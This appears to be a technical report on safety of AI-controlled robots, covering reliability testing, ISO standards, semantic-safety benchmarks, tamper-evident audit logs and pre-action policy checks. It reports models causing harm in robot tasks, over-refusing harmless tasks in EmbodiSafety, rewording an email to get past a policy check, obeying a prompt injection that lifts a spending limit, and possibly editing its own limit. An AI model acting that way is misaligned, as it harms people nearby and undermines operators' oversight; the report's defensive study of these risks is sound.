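Testing could in principle show that a network is this reliable. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours, a tester needs about 3 million hours without a failure. That would take one robot about 342 years, or a fleet of 1,000 about four months. The result would apply only to places like those where the fleet had worked, and the tester might have to start again after each update to the model.

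Benchmark results fall far short of this standard. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested models on AI-generated videos of accidents, asking for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and its answer was within half a second of the human raters' in 56% of the videos. Newer models may do better, but a safety function at level d can't be half a second late in even 1% of cases.

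#### What the ISO/IEC documents advise

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives advice on AI and functional safety, the field that deals with the reliability of safety functions. It sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function. At the highest level, AI is part of the function and can act by itself. Lower down, developers use AI only to help design the function. At level C, AI is outside the function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by triggering it more often. At level D, AI is separated from the function well enough that it can't affect it.

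TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for class I. Those standards are not enough for class II, but developers can identify other methods that make up for the shortfall. Nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods for class III. A general-purpose model that decided when to stop a robot would probably be in class III.

The advice in TR 5469 includes a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits, and backups that don't use AI. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements and a maker can't claim to conform to it. ISO and IEC have been drafting a follow-up, the TS 22440 series, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

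#### Keeping the model outside the safety function

Robot makers usually rely on a separate safety controller to protect people. The model then needs no performance level, and an assessor has to examine only the scanner, the controller and the brakes, which are small enough to specify and test.

Google DeepMind's documents support this division. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes the orchestrator's ability to stop a robot near people as a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. But in the orchestrator's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. The company also describes its models' ability to stop near people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*.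 An integrator can treat a stop by the model as an extra precaution but still needs the scanner.

However, separation is rarely complete. If the agent keeps sending the warehouse robot down the busiest aisle, the scanner has to stop it more often, and a hidden fault in the scanner is more likely to hurt someone. This would put the agent at level C rather than D. The integrator should therefore design the safety function for how the agent drives the robot in practice, which may change with an update.

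The controller also protects only against what it measures. It can keep an arm at a safe distance from a person, but it doesn't detect whether the bottle in the gripper contains water or acid.

### When a safe movement does harm

Robot developers usually measure progress by the share of tasks a robot completes, which is a poor measure of safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites SafeVLA-Bench, a test in which robot policies that completed more than 90% of tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18–28% of runs. Some of these failures are collisions that a better controller could prevent, not failures of semantic safety.

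*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) isolates semantic failures by pairing scenes that require the same movement. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. The pairs matter because a clumsy robot can look safe if it fails to reach the socket, even when it hasn't recognised the danger. The researchers therefore recorded whether the robot approached the target, whether it reached an almost irreversible point, and whether it finished.

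Chen and colleagues trained four action models on safe tasks only. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, and experiments with a physical arm showed the same pattern. The researchers then tried two remedies. A second model that checked actions missed whatever it couldn't recognise. Training on examples of refusal taught the robots to react to superficial features, which failed when a safe scene and a dangerous one looked alike.

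#### From written questions to robot arms

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests the models that plan a robot's actions, not those that control its movements. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo gave the desired answer about 90% of the time.

The second version, from September 2025, is harder. Jindal and colleagues used 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images. On the written scenarios, the three leading models picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the best models scored only 74% when judging how a proposed action would affect the risk. On video, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

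The images tested whether models could apply the limits of a particular robot. For example, a model might be told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kg and asked to point to the objects the robot can lift. Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases and made the most errors over the shape and type of gripper.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 and tests the orchestrator as an agent. Parada says the tests cover refusing unsafe tool calls, predicting whether a task is possible and asking a person for help when uncertain. These are closer to the warehouse agent's decisions than multiple-choice questions about injuries are.

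Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since tested newer general-purpose models on complete tasks in *LEASH*. The models controlled robot arms in 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each, and 13 physical tasks, with one run each. In some tasks the robot should refuse the instruction, and in others it has to plan a safe route, react to a surprise such as a cat jumping into the target basket, ignore a planted note, or remember something the user said earlier. People judged each run and counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

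The researchers then added three checks. A separate, faster model scores the instruction, each proposed action, and each attempt to open the gripper or pour, and it blocks anything that scores low. The planning model also receives the safety rules.

| Model | Harm in simulation | With checks | Harm in 13 physical runs | With checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 | 0 |
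| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 | 5 |

Without the checks, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water and put a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The models did worst at planning around hazards that the instruction didn't mention. Part of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from poor control of the arm. Grok, for example, hit its own wrist camera.

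The checks clearly help, but 13 runs without harm are weak evidence of safety. A robot that caused harm in a fifth of all runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 13 without any. Because the checks also use a learned model, they raise the same certification problem as the planner.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports much worse results for requests that sound harmless but are dangerous in the given scene. In one example, the user asks the agent to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. Other scenes include an empty pot on an induction hob and hazardous liquids in a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe result in 12 of the 17 simulated tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and in 16 at its highest. It never refused or asked for confirmation, so the lower number of unsafe results at the lowest setting came from failed attempts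 rather than caution. In two trials on a physical arm, it rubbed a bare memory module with a wet tissue and poured water over another.

Both research teams chose hazardous situations, so their figures don't show how often a robot would cause harm in a normal working day. Sun and Zhang's set of tasks is also small, and every task in it should make a careful agent stop.

Models can also be too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,632 tasks with images from generated videos. In each task, the model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In tasks that follow a robot over time, it can also try to recover from a failure or call a person. The model passes only if it chooses the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next step.

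Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. It never went ahead with a harmful request, but it refused, questioned or restricted 49.2% of the harmless tasks on single images. Models made for robots did far worse. RoboBrain2.0-7B went ahead with 83.5% of the harmful requests in sequences. Three other experts labelled a sample of the tasks, and their majority response matched the benchmark's in more than 90% of cases, so the tasks are not hopelessly ambiguous.

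After Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples, it stopped accepting harmful requests, but in sequences it held back on 71.9% of harmless tasks, up from 47.4%. Four of the five models that Zhu and colleagues tested on the physical arm never managed to move a cleaver safely around a person's hand or to hand over a small knife, and in many of these trials the robot never started the required movement. A warehouse operator would struggle to use a robot that holds back on so many harmless jobs, and the operator might loosen its rules to get work done.

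### Does risk assessment already cover these hazards?

On one view, the standards already cover semantic hazards, and integrators only need to apply them properly. Integrators already have to assess the whole application, including the objects the robot handles and foreseeable misuse. Someone who installs a robot in a laboratory should therefore ask what happens if it picks up the wrong bottle. They could keep chemicals that react dangerously with each other in separate rooms, so that the robot couldn't mix them however badly its model judged the situation.

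The benchmarks give this view some support. Jindal and colleagues drew on ISO 10218-1 and ISO/TS 15066 for the physical limits in their tests. Chen and colleagues based their hazard categories, which include contaminated food, toxic substances and fire, partly on ISO 13482.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, disagree, arguing that ISO's robot standards cover collision forces, emergency stops and similar physical matters but include no test of whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise when it should decline. Their company, Wybe Labs, proposes its own certification scheme for these abilities, so it has an interest in finding a gap. Their description fits the safety functions in ISO 10218, but they give too little weight to the integrator's duty to assess the application.

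The recalled children's medicine is a good test of the disagreement. ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, which would include a child made sick by the medicine. European machinery law also requires machines that handle food or medicines to avoid causing infection or illness, so machine safety already covers some harm caused through products. An integrator who thought of recalls could require a policy check on batch numbers, and the model wouldn't need to judge anything about medicine.

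But the usual method, ISO 13849-1's risk graph, fits this hazard poorly because its questions about exposure and avoidance are meant for people near the machine. They have no sensible answer for a customer in another city, so the integrator can't use the graph to find a performance level for the batch check.

The medicine may also have been safe when the integrator finished the assessment and been recalled a year later. The integrator would have to anticipate that safe stock can become unsafe, and name someone in the assessment to keep the list up to date.

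The agent can also take on jobs that nobody assessed. A conventional robot usually needs a new program for a new job, which gives the integrator a chance to reassess the risks. But a supervisor can tell the agent in one sentence to do a new job, such as making up gift baskets from slow-selling stock. If the agent puts a peanut snack in a basket for a customer with an allergy, the batch check won't detect the problem.

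The draft standards for mobile robots won't help much here. Neither ISO 25785-1 nor ISO 26058-1 covers hazards from inherently dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metals, and both leave applications to a second part that ISO has not yet developed.

Risk assessment works for semantic hazards as long as the integrator can list the robot's jobs and the ways they could go wrong. An operator can make such a list possible again by restricting the robot to approved goods and destinations, but this removes some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive. Even then, a recalled medicine would stay on the approved list until someone removed it.

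## What must a log contain before an auditor can reach a verdict?

Restricting the agent to approved goods and destinations limits what can go wrong, but someone still has to find out what happened after an incident. A customer may report that the warehouse shipped a recalled medicine, or a worker may complain that the arm swung a heavy carton past their head. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can decide whether the system obeyed its rules and, if it didn't, who was responsible. Auditability means that the evidence needed for that decision exists, and auditing means reconstructing events from it.

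Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is true almost by definition given what they mean by "accountable". A court might still make the operator pay without seeing a log, for instance under a law that doesn't require proof of fault, but nobody would learn what the agent had done.

### Five conditions for a verdict

To reach a defensible verdict, an auditor must establish what the action was, its context, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible, using a record that people can trust. Each of these places a different requirement on the log, and a log can fail any one of them while meeting the others.

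| Condition | Auditor's question | Example of a log that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | It lists a purchase but not the quantity |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | It omits two attempts that a policy check blocked |
| Checkable policies | Did the action comply? | It lacks a field that the rule depends on |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | It has the robot's command but not who asked for it |
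| Protected evidence | Is the record genuine? | Staff can edit it without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues measure the first condition with two numbers. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that are preserved for each recorded action. Suppose the warehouse agent makes 200 purchases and the log has an entry for each, so coverage is 100%. If each entry needs the supplier, item, quantity, price and time but contains only the time, fidelity is 20%, and an auditor can't tell whether the agent ordered 400 cartons of tape or 4,000.

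A log must cover the whole run, including phases such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who saw only the sent email wouldn't know to ask whether the agent had reworded it to get past the check. A harder problem is that when a log has no approval phase, an auditor can't tell whether nobody gave approval or the recorder missed it. Marking the start and end of each phase might help, but the researchers treat the problem as unsolved.

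Responsibility often runs through a chain in which a supervisor instructs the agent, the agent calls a tool, and the tool commands the robot. The last link is the easiest to record. Even Aegis, the same group's gate for tool calls, records the immediate executor but only part of the chain behind it.

Under the framework, each operator chooses its own thresholds for passing, and Nian and colleagues give no evidence on what coverage or fidelity is good enough. They also accept that robots may need conditions beyond these five.

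### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Software can mechanically check some rules, such as "Purchases above €5,000 need approval", from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues call these structural policies. "Never reveal anything that could identify a customer" is not a structural policy, because someone has to judge what could identify a person.

A structural policy has three possible verdicts: comply, violate and undecidable. If a field that a rule needs is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the verdict is undecidable, because a decision requires all the fields the rule needs. Adding more entries that lack the same field wouldn't help.

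Take the rule "no load over 5 kg within 2 m of a person without approval". The log might contain this entry for one movement of the warehouse arm:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Entry number | 48,213 |
| Start of movement | 14:07:32.4 |
| Requested by | Order agent, for order 7731 |
| Command | Move carton from rack C4 to belt 2 |
| Load | 7.2 kg |
| Closest person during the movement | 1.4 m |
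| Rule checked | Heavy loads, version 3 |
| Approval | Supervisor 12, at 14:07:21, for this movement only |
| Result | Carton on belt at 14:07:41.0 |
| Hash of entry 48,212 | 9f3a…c107 |

The load was over 5 kg and a person came within 2 m, so the arm needed approval. The supervisor approved the movement 11 seconds before it began, so the verdict is "comply". If the approval field were "none", the verdict would be "violate".

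If the log has no approval field at all, and no other entry records approvals, the auditor can still see the weight, the distance, the time and the order, but can't tell whether the supervisor approved the movement, so the verdict is undecidable. The auditor could ask the supervisor, but would then be relying on the memory of someone under investigation.

| Load | Closest person | Approval field | Verdict |
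| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.2 kg | 1.4 m | Supervisor 12 | Comply |
| 7.2 kg | 1.4 m | "None" | Violate |
| 7.2 kg | 1.4 m | Missing | Undecidable |
| 3.0 kg | 1.4 m | Missing | Comply |

Under the formal result, the rule is undecidable whenever a required field is missing. The last row departs slightly from this, because an auditor can clear a 3 kg load without knowing whether it was approved, since the rule doesn't restrict it. The missing field matters only for movements that needed approval, but those are the ones an auditor most wants to check.

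A distance measured only at the start of the movement wouldn't be enough for a verdict if the worker walked closer halfway through. An approval that doesn't name a particular movement could be used to justify many others. Operators should therefore write their rules first and work out the log's fields from them. If the warehouse later adds a rule about the temperature of medicines, it can't apply that rule to old entries that contain no temperature.

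### Making later changes detectable

A complete entry is weak evidence if the operator can edit it after an accident. Designers can make a log tamper-evident in three steps, each fixing a weakness left by the one before.

They start with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. The recorder stores in each entry the hash of the previous one, which itself depends on the hash before that:

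h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

If someone changes the load in entry 48,213 from 7.2 kg to 4.2 kg, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 48,214. But calculating a hash requires no secret, so a forger with access to the whole log can recalculate every later hash and produce a consistent chain.

Digital signatures make it harder to alter a log undetected. The recorder signs each entry or batch with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't sign a rebuilt chain, but the key holder can. In the warehouse, that is probably the operator, who may have the most to gain from changing the record.

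Outside anchoring helps detect tampering by a dishonest key holder. At regular intervals, the recorder sends its latest hash to someone the operator doesn't control, such as an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. The hash doesn't reveal what the entries contain. If the operator later rebuilds the chain, the new hash won't match the one the outsider holds. The operator can still rewrite anything recorded since the last anchor, so more frequent anchoring gives better protection.

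Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection as 0 (none), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed). Because the scale stops at signatures, a signed log that the operator could rebuild gets the same top grade as one protected by outside anchoring.

None of these steps makes the entries complete or true. If a technician moves the arm with a hand-held control and the recorder covers only tool calls, the chain stays intact but has no entry for that movement. If a faulty scanner measures 2.4 metres instead of 1.4, the recorder will sign the wrong figure, and the rule will seem not to apply. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes a similar point about ROS 2, widely used robot software whose security features protect messages from tampering in transit but don't establish that the data match the robot's physical state.

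### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that combines a hash chain with anchoring on a blockchain. It stores eight fields for each event:

- intent: the tool and arguments that the model proposed;
- policy evaluation: the rules that a check applied, their version and the results;
- human approval: who approved the action, when, and what the system showed them;
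- execution: the command that actually ran;
- effects: the result, change or error that followed;
- context: the documents and tool results that the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment;
- code: the versions of the agent and its tools;
- delegation: which agent asked for the action, and with what authority.

Recording what the agent proposed separately from what its tools did would help an auditor find the source of an error, such as a mistaken order for 4,000 cartons. If the agent proposed 400 and the purchasing tool ordered 4,000, the fault lies in the tool.

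The recorder groups events into batches of, for example, 100. It builds a Merkle tree from each batch by hashing the events in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results until a single hash remains. The recorder combines this final hash with the previous batch's and puts only the result on the blockchain. To prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100, the operator needs to supply about seven hashes and can keep the other 99 events private.

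Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and added the layers one at a time:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With batches | With anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit or delete an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final event because no later entry contained its hash. It also couldn't detect a second version of the log, since each version was internally consistent. There were no false alarms.

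Recording an event took a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. The researchers estimate the fees for 100,000 events at $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With one event a second and batches of 100, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds and raise the fees on the cheaper network to about $23.

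Separate fields also made the log easier to search. When the researchers looked for a particular policy check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. But the researchers planted the incidents and wrote the searches themselves, and they compared their recorder with a plain log rather than a mature product. Most of the events were synthetic, and only 38, from five coding tasks, were real. The experiments therefore give better evidence about overhead and tampering than about how quickly investigators would solve a real case.

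The design doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. As one remedy, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running, but they haven't built this. They also think a blockchain is worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper. The warehouse and its supplier could instead name a timestamping service in their contract. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic event recording for high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe any of these cryptographic methods.

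### What is known about present logs

Nian and colleagues used a security scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to assess current practice. The scanner, described in *Agent Audit* (2026), checks for risky code, exposed credentials, unsafe settings and excessive privileges. It reported 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

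These findings are only indirect evidence about logs, because the security of a project's tools doesn't determine whether it keeps a good log. They are still relevant because an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to falsify its records. The count may also be too high, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When the group scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the scanner, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

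Nian and colleagues reviewed published research and found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes. They examined no commercial systems. They also haven't tested logs directly, which would mean running the agents and comparing their logs with an independent record of what they did.

#### Finding the agent at fault without a log

In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what an auditor could recover from damaged records. They took transcripts of failed tasks that several agents had worked on together, with labels identifying the agent at fault, and ran three automated methods to try to identify that agent. They also tested hidden signals, which each agent embeds by slightly adjusting its word choice according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each passage.

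| Condition of the transcript | Correct agent named | With hidden signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Boundaries between messages corrupted | 25–34% | 35–37% |
| Agents' identities removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |

The near-zero result is unsurprising, because the transcript no longer named anyone. But even with complete transcripts that identified every agent, the best method was right only slightly more than half the time, so an auditor with a good log still has difficult work to do.

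Hidden signals recovered part of what was lost, but the method works only if the agents cooperate, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. It probably wouldn't work on a robot command of a few numbers, which contains too little text. It also doesn't show whether an agent followed a rule.

### Recording a moving machine

If the warehouse agent generates one 512-byte event a second, its log grows by about 44 MB a day. If the robot's controller records the position, speed and torque of six joints 1,000 times a second, using four bytes for each value, its log grows by about 6 GB a day. One camera recording at 5 megabits a second adds another 54 GB.

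These streams also arrive in different formats and at different rates. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a prototype black box, built on a Raspberry Pi computer, that must handle this. Robots share no standard communication protocol, so its designers used a file that lists each robot's data sources, plus filters that convert the data to a common form.

The clocks have to agree too. Suppose an auditor takes the arm's position from the controller and the worker's position from the scanner. If the two clocks differ by 0.4 seconds and the worker is walking at 1.6 metres per second, the worker's recorded position will be wrong by 0.64 metres. That error could make a distance of 1.4 metres appear to be more than 2 metres, so that a violation of the load rule looks like compliance.

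Recorders usually limit storage with a ring buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which new data overwrite the oldest. A trigger, such as a collision, saves the data from just before the event. The operator has to choose the triggers well. A protective stop or a sudden force on the arm could save the robot's last minute of video, but delivering a recalled medicine would not. It therefore makes sense to keep the small log of tool calls in full and use ring buffers for the large sensor streams.

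#### What car recorders capture

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets requirements for event data recorders in cars and vans. The recorder must save data if the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if certain safety devices, such as airbags, activate. It must have room for at least three events, lock the data from the most serious ones against overwriting, and be impossible to switch off.

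A robot would need different triggers. The warehouse arm moves at one metre per second, or 3.6 km/h, so even if it hit someone and stopped instantly, its speed would change by less than half the car threshold.

The regulation requires only the last five seconds of speed, braking and steering data before the crash, at two samples a second. In *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the American regulator NHTSA decided to require 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or 200 samples instead of ten. After petitions against the rule, the agency gave manufacturers more time, with a four-year phase-in starting on 1 September 2028 (Federal Register, 2026).

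Even a longer recording may not explain a decision made by software. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* points out that simple recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

#### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) drafts an open standard for a recorder whose records can include a robot's decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. Each record includes the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, so an investigator can correct for any difference between them.

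The draft has weaknesses as a basis for audits. It makes every sensor, movement and decision field optional, so a record with little more than the time could conform. It suggests recording movement and short-range sensor data every two seconds, in which time the warehouse arm could travel two metres. The ring buffer has no trigger that locks records, so a robot that keeps working after an accident will eventually overwrite the evidence. The draft gives each record a non-cryptographic checksum, which can catch accidental damage but not a deliberate change.

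The draft's sample log shows why timestamps matter. One command is timestamped almost 11 seconds earlier than the record before it, probably because of a copying error. In a real investigation, nobody could be sure whether the clock had jumped or someone had altered the log.

#### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a standard on transparency that covers both robots and systems that exist only as software. IEEE published it in March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which sets separate levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For investigators, the levels for robots are roughly:

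1. a device that can play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident;
2. a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements;
3. a log that follows an existing standard and also includes high-level decisions;
4. the reasons for those decisions as well;
5. tools that help investigators visualise the log.

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, and level 1 for users requires only a manual. A robot could therefore comply without any log. The drafters say a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and expect makers to state a level for each group. A warehouse operator using the standard in a contract should name the level for accident investigators. The operator would still have to specify the recorder, because the draft describes the recorder's functions only in general terms.

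Neither the car regulation nor the ethical black box draft has a field for approvals. Under IEEE 7001, an approval given to the robot might count as a user command, but one given in the agent's software might not. A robot could comply with any of these documents and still not log enough for an auditor to decide whether it followed the load rule.

### Privacy and retention

A log good enough for an audit also tracks people at work. In the warehouse, it shows which supervisor approved each movement and how quickly, and the cameras film everyone who walks past. UNECE avoids part of this problem by leaving out the driver's identity, the location, the date and time, audio and video. The warehouse can't leave out all of these, because an auditor needs to know when someone approved a movement and whether they had the authority.

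The log can leave out facts that no rule uses. The load rule depends on how close a person was, not on who it was, so the log can record the distance the scanner measured without identifying the person. Supervisors can appear under labels such as "Supervisor 12", with the list of names stored elsewhere.

Role-based access protects much of the rest by giving people only the data their job requires. The supervisor might see jobs and results, a safety engineer distances and stops, and an outside auditor only the entries for one incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues enforce such limits by encrypting each event with its own key, so an operator can open just three events out of a thousand. But the keys for a batch all come from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

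Operators need a retention period as well as access rules. A customer might discover the recalled medicine a year after delivery, when the video is gone and a short retention period would have removed the tool calls too. But data protection law may require the operator to delete personal data sooner. Encryption partly solves this problem, because the operator can destroy the key and leave the hash chain intact. The operator also has to deal with the batch key, which can be used to recreate the key for each event. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this always satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

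Workers also have reason to fear that managers will use safety data against them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that in aviation, information from major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. A warehouse could adopt a similar rule for near misses. The rule would be harder to apply to the whole log, because one reason for keeping the log is to assign responsibility.

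### Does a model's written reasoning belong in the log?

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out of the log the reasoning that many language models write before they act, although an investigator would want to read it. Its form varies between models and versions, it may contain private or commercially sensitive information, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. By contrast, level 4 of IEEE 7001 requires the log to include the reasons for decisions, and the ethical black box has an optional field for them.

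This disagreement partly reflects different kinds of robot. In the black box draft, a sample entry gives "obstacle detected" as the reason for a left turn. In a robot that follows fixed rules, that can be the actual condition that caused the turn. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may sound convincing but omit something that affected the choice. The IEEE drafters worried that a system's own interpretation of events could introduce errors into the record, and they cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

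It is probably best to keep the agent's reasoning where contracts and privacy law allow, but to store it apart from the main log, with tighter access and a shorter retention period. No verdict should depend on it. If the agent wrote that the supervisor had approved a movement, the auditor should still check the approval field. If the agent mentioned the recall notice but shipped the medicine anyway, the investigator has a strong lead and can check whether the agent had retrieved the notice. Even if the reasoning never mentions the recall, the agent may have seen it.

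## How can a rule be checked before each action, and the check itself be audited?

A log can record that the agent bought 4,000 cartons of tape, but the supplier may have shipped them by the time anyone reads the log. To prevent the purchase, the warehouse needs a policy check before the order goes out. It also needs records of the check, or nobody will notice if the check has been approving the wrong purchases for months.

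### From proposal to decision

When the agent's model outputs a tool call, a policy enforcement point intercepts the call before it runs. Every action has to pass through this component, which can allow the action, block it or hold it for a person to review. The enforcement point usually leaves the evaluation to a policy engine, a separate program that applies the rules. It sends the engine a description of the request, then carries out and records the engine's decision.

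According to *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the description names the organisation, the caller's identity and role, the tool, its arguments and the target, such as a web address. It also includes counts of recent calls, so a rule can limit how often an agent does something. One rule in the paper allows three calls a minute and treats three identical calls within five minutes as a loop.

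The engine needs to see a call's arguments because a list of permitted tools isn't enough. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage computer clusters, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program should run. With most numbers the command is routine, but with zero it shuts the program down. Similarly, a purchasing tool can buy 400 cartons or 4,000.

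### A rule for the purchasing tool

The warehouse might write this rule, in which the figures are invented:

```
PURCHASING RULE, VERSION 7

IF any required field is missing
    BLOCK
IF the supplier is not on the approved list
    BLOCK

total = quantity × price on the supplier's price list

IF total is €5,000 or less
    ALLOW
IF a supervisor has approved this exact request
    ALLOW
OTHERWISE
    HOLD for a supervisor
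```

Suppose tape costs €9 a carton, and the agent makes three requests:

| Request | Total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 cartons from an approved supplier | €3,600 | Allow |
| 4,000 cartons from an approved supplier | €36,000 | Hold |
| 400 cartons from an unknown web shop | Not calculated | Block |

The rule checks the supplier first, so a supervisor can't approve a purchase from the web shop until the shop is on the approved list. The engine also looks up the price itself, since an agent that has misread a quantity may have misread the price too.

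When the supervisor opens the second request, she should see the supplier, the quantity, the total and the order that prompted it. If she approves, the enforcement point runs the rule again with her approval attached, and that approval covers only this request. The warehouse also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For tape, an unanswered request should probably expire, because running short for a day costs less than storing 3,600 unwanted cartons.

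The rule would not catch every misread quantity. If the warehouse needed 40 cartons and the agent ordered 400, the total would still be under the limit.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

The warehouse could instead write the spending limit into the agent's instructions. The model would probably follow it most of the time, but it also reads outside text that may contain instructions of its own, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. A supplier's product page might state that the limit no longer applies to its customers, and the model might then ignore the limit. A program that compares €36,000 with €5,000 avoids this problem because it doesn't read the product page.

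It also matters where this program runs. If it runs alongside an agent that can edit files or execute code, the agent could change the limit or contact the supplier directly. It might do so without any hostile aim, treating the check as one more fault to fix while trying to complete a failed order. The operator can block direct orders by giving the supplier's log-in details only to the enforcement point, so that the supplier rejects an order that arrives any other way.

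Tools can change as well, so the gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* stores a hash of each tool's description when someone approves the tool. This makes later changes to the description detectable. The gateway also treats whatever a tool returns as untrusted.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that protects its policy engine even from the company that owns the server. Omega runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor shields from that company. Inside the virtual machine, the processor enforces three levels of privilege, with a small monitor at the highest level, the policy engine and log storage below it, and the agents and language model at the lowest. An attacker who took over an agent could therefore not alter the memory in which Omega evaluates the rules. For each action, Omega adds an entry to a tamper-evident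 log that links the output to the agent's identity, its input, its context and the policy.

A separate machine of this kind for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start, so Omega runs many agents in one. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega's policies prevented a range of attacks in a benchmark for tool connections. Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks, attempts to overload the system or side channels (leaks through things like timing). It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as it did when Omega verified it, and it protects rules whether or not they are well written. The design makes most sense for a company that rents its servers and doesn't fully trust the provider.

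### What tests of software checks found

#### Aegis

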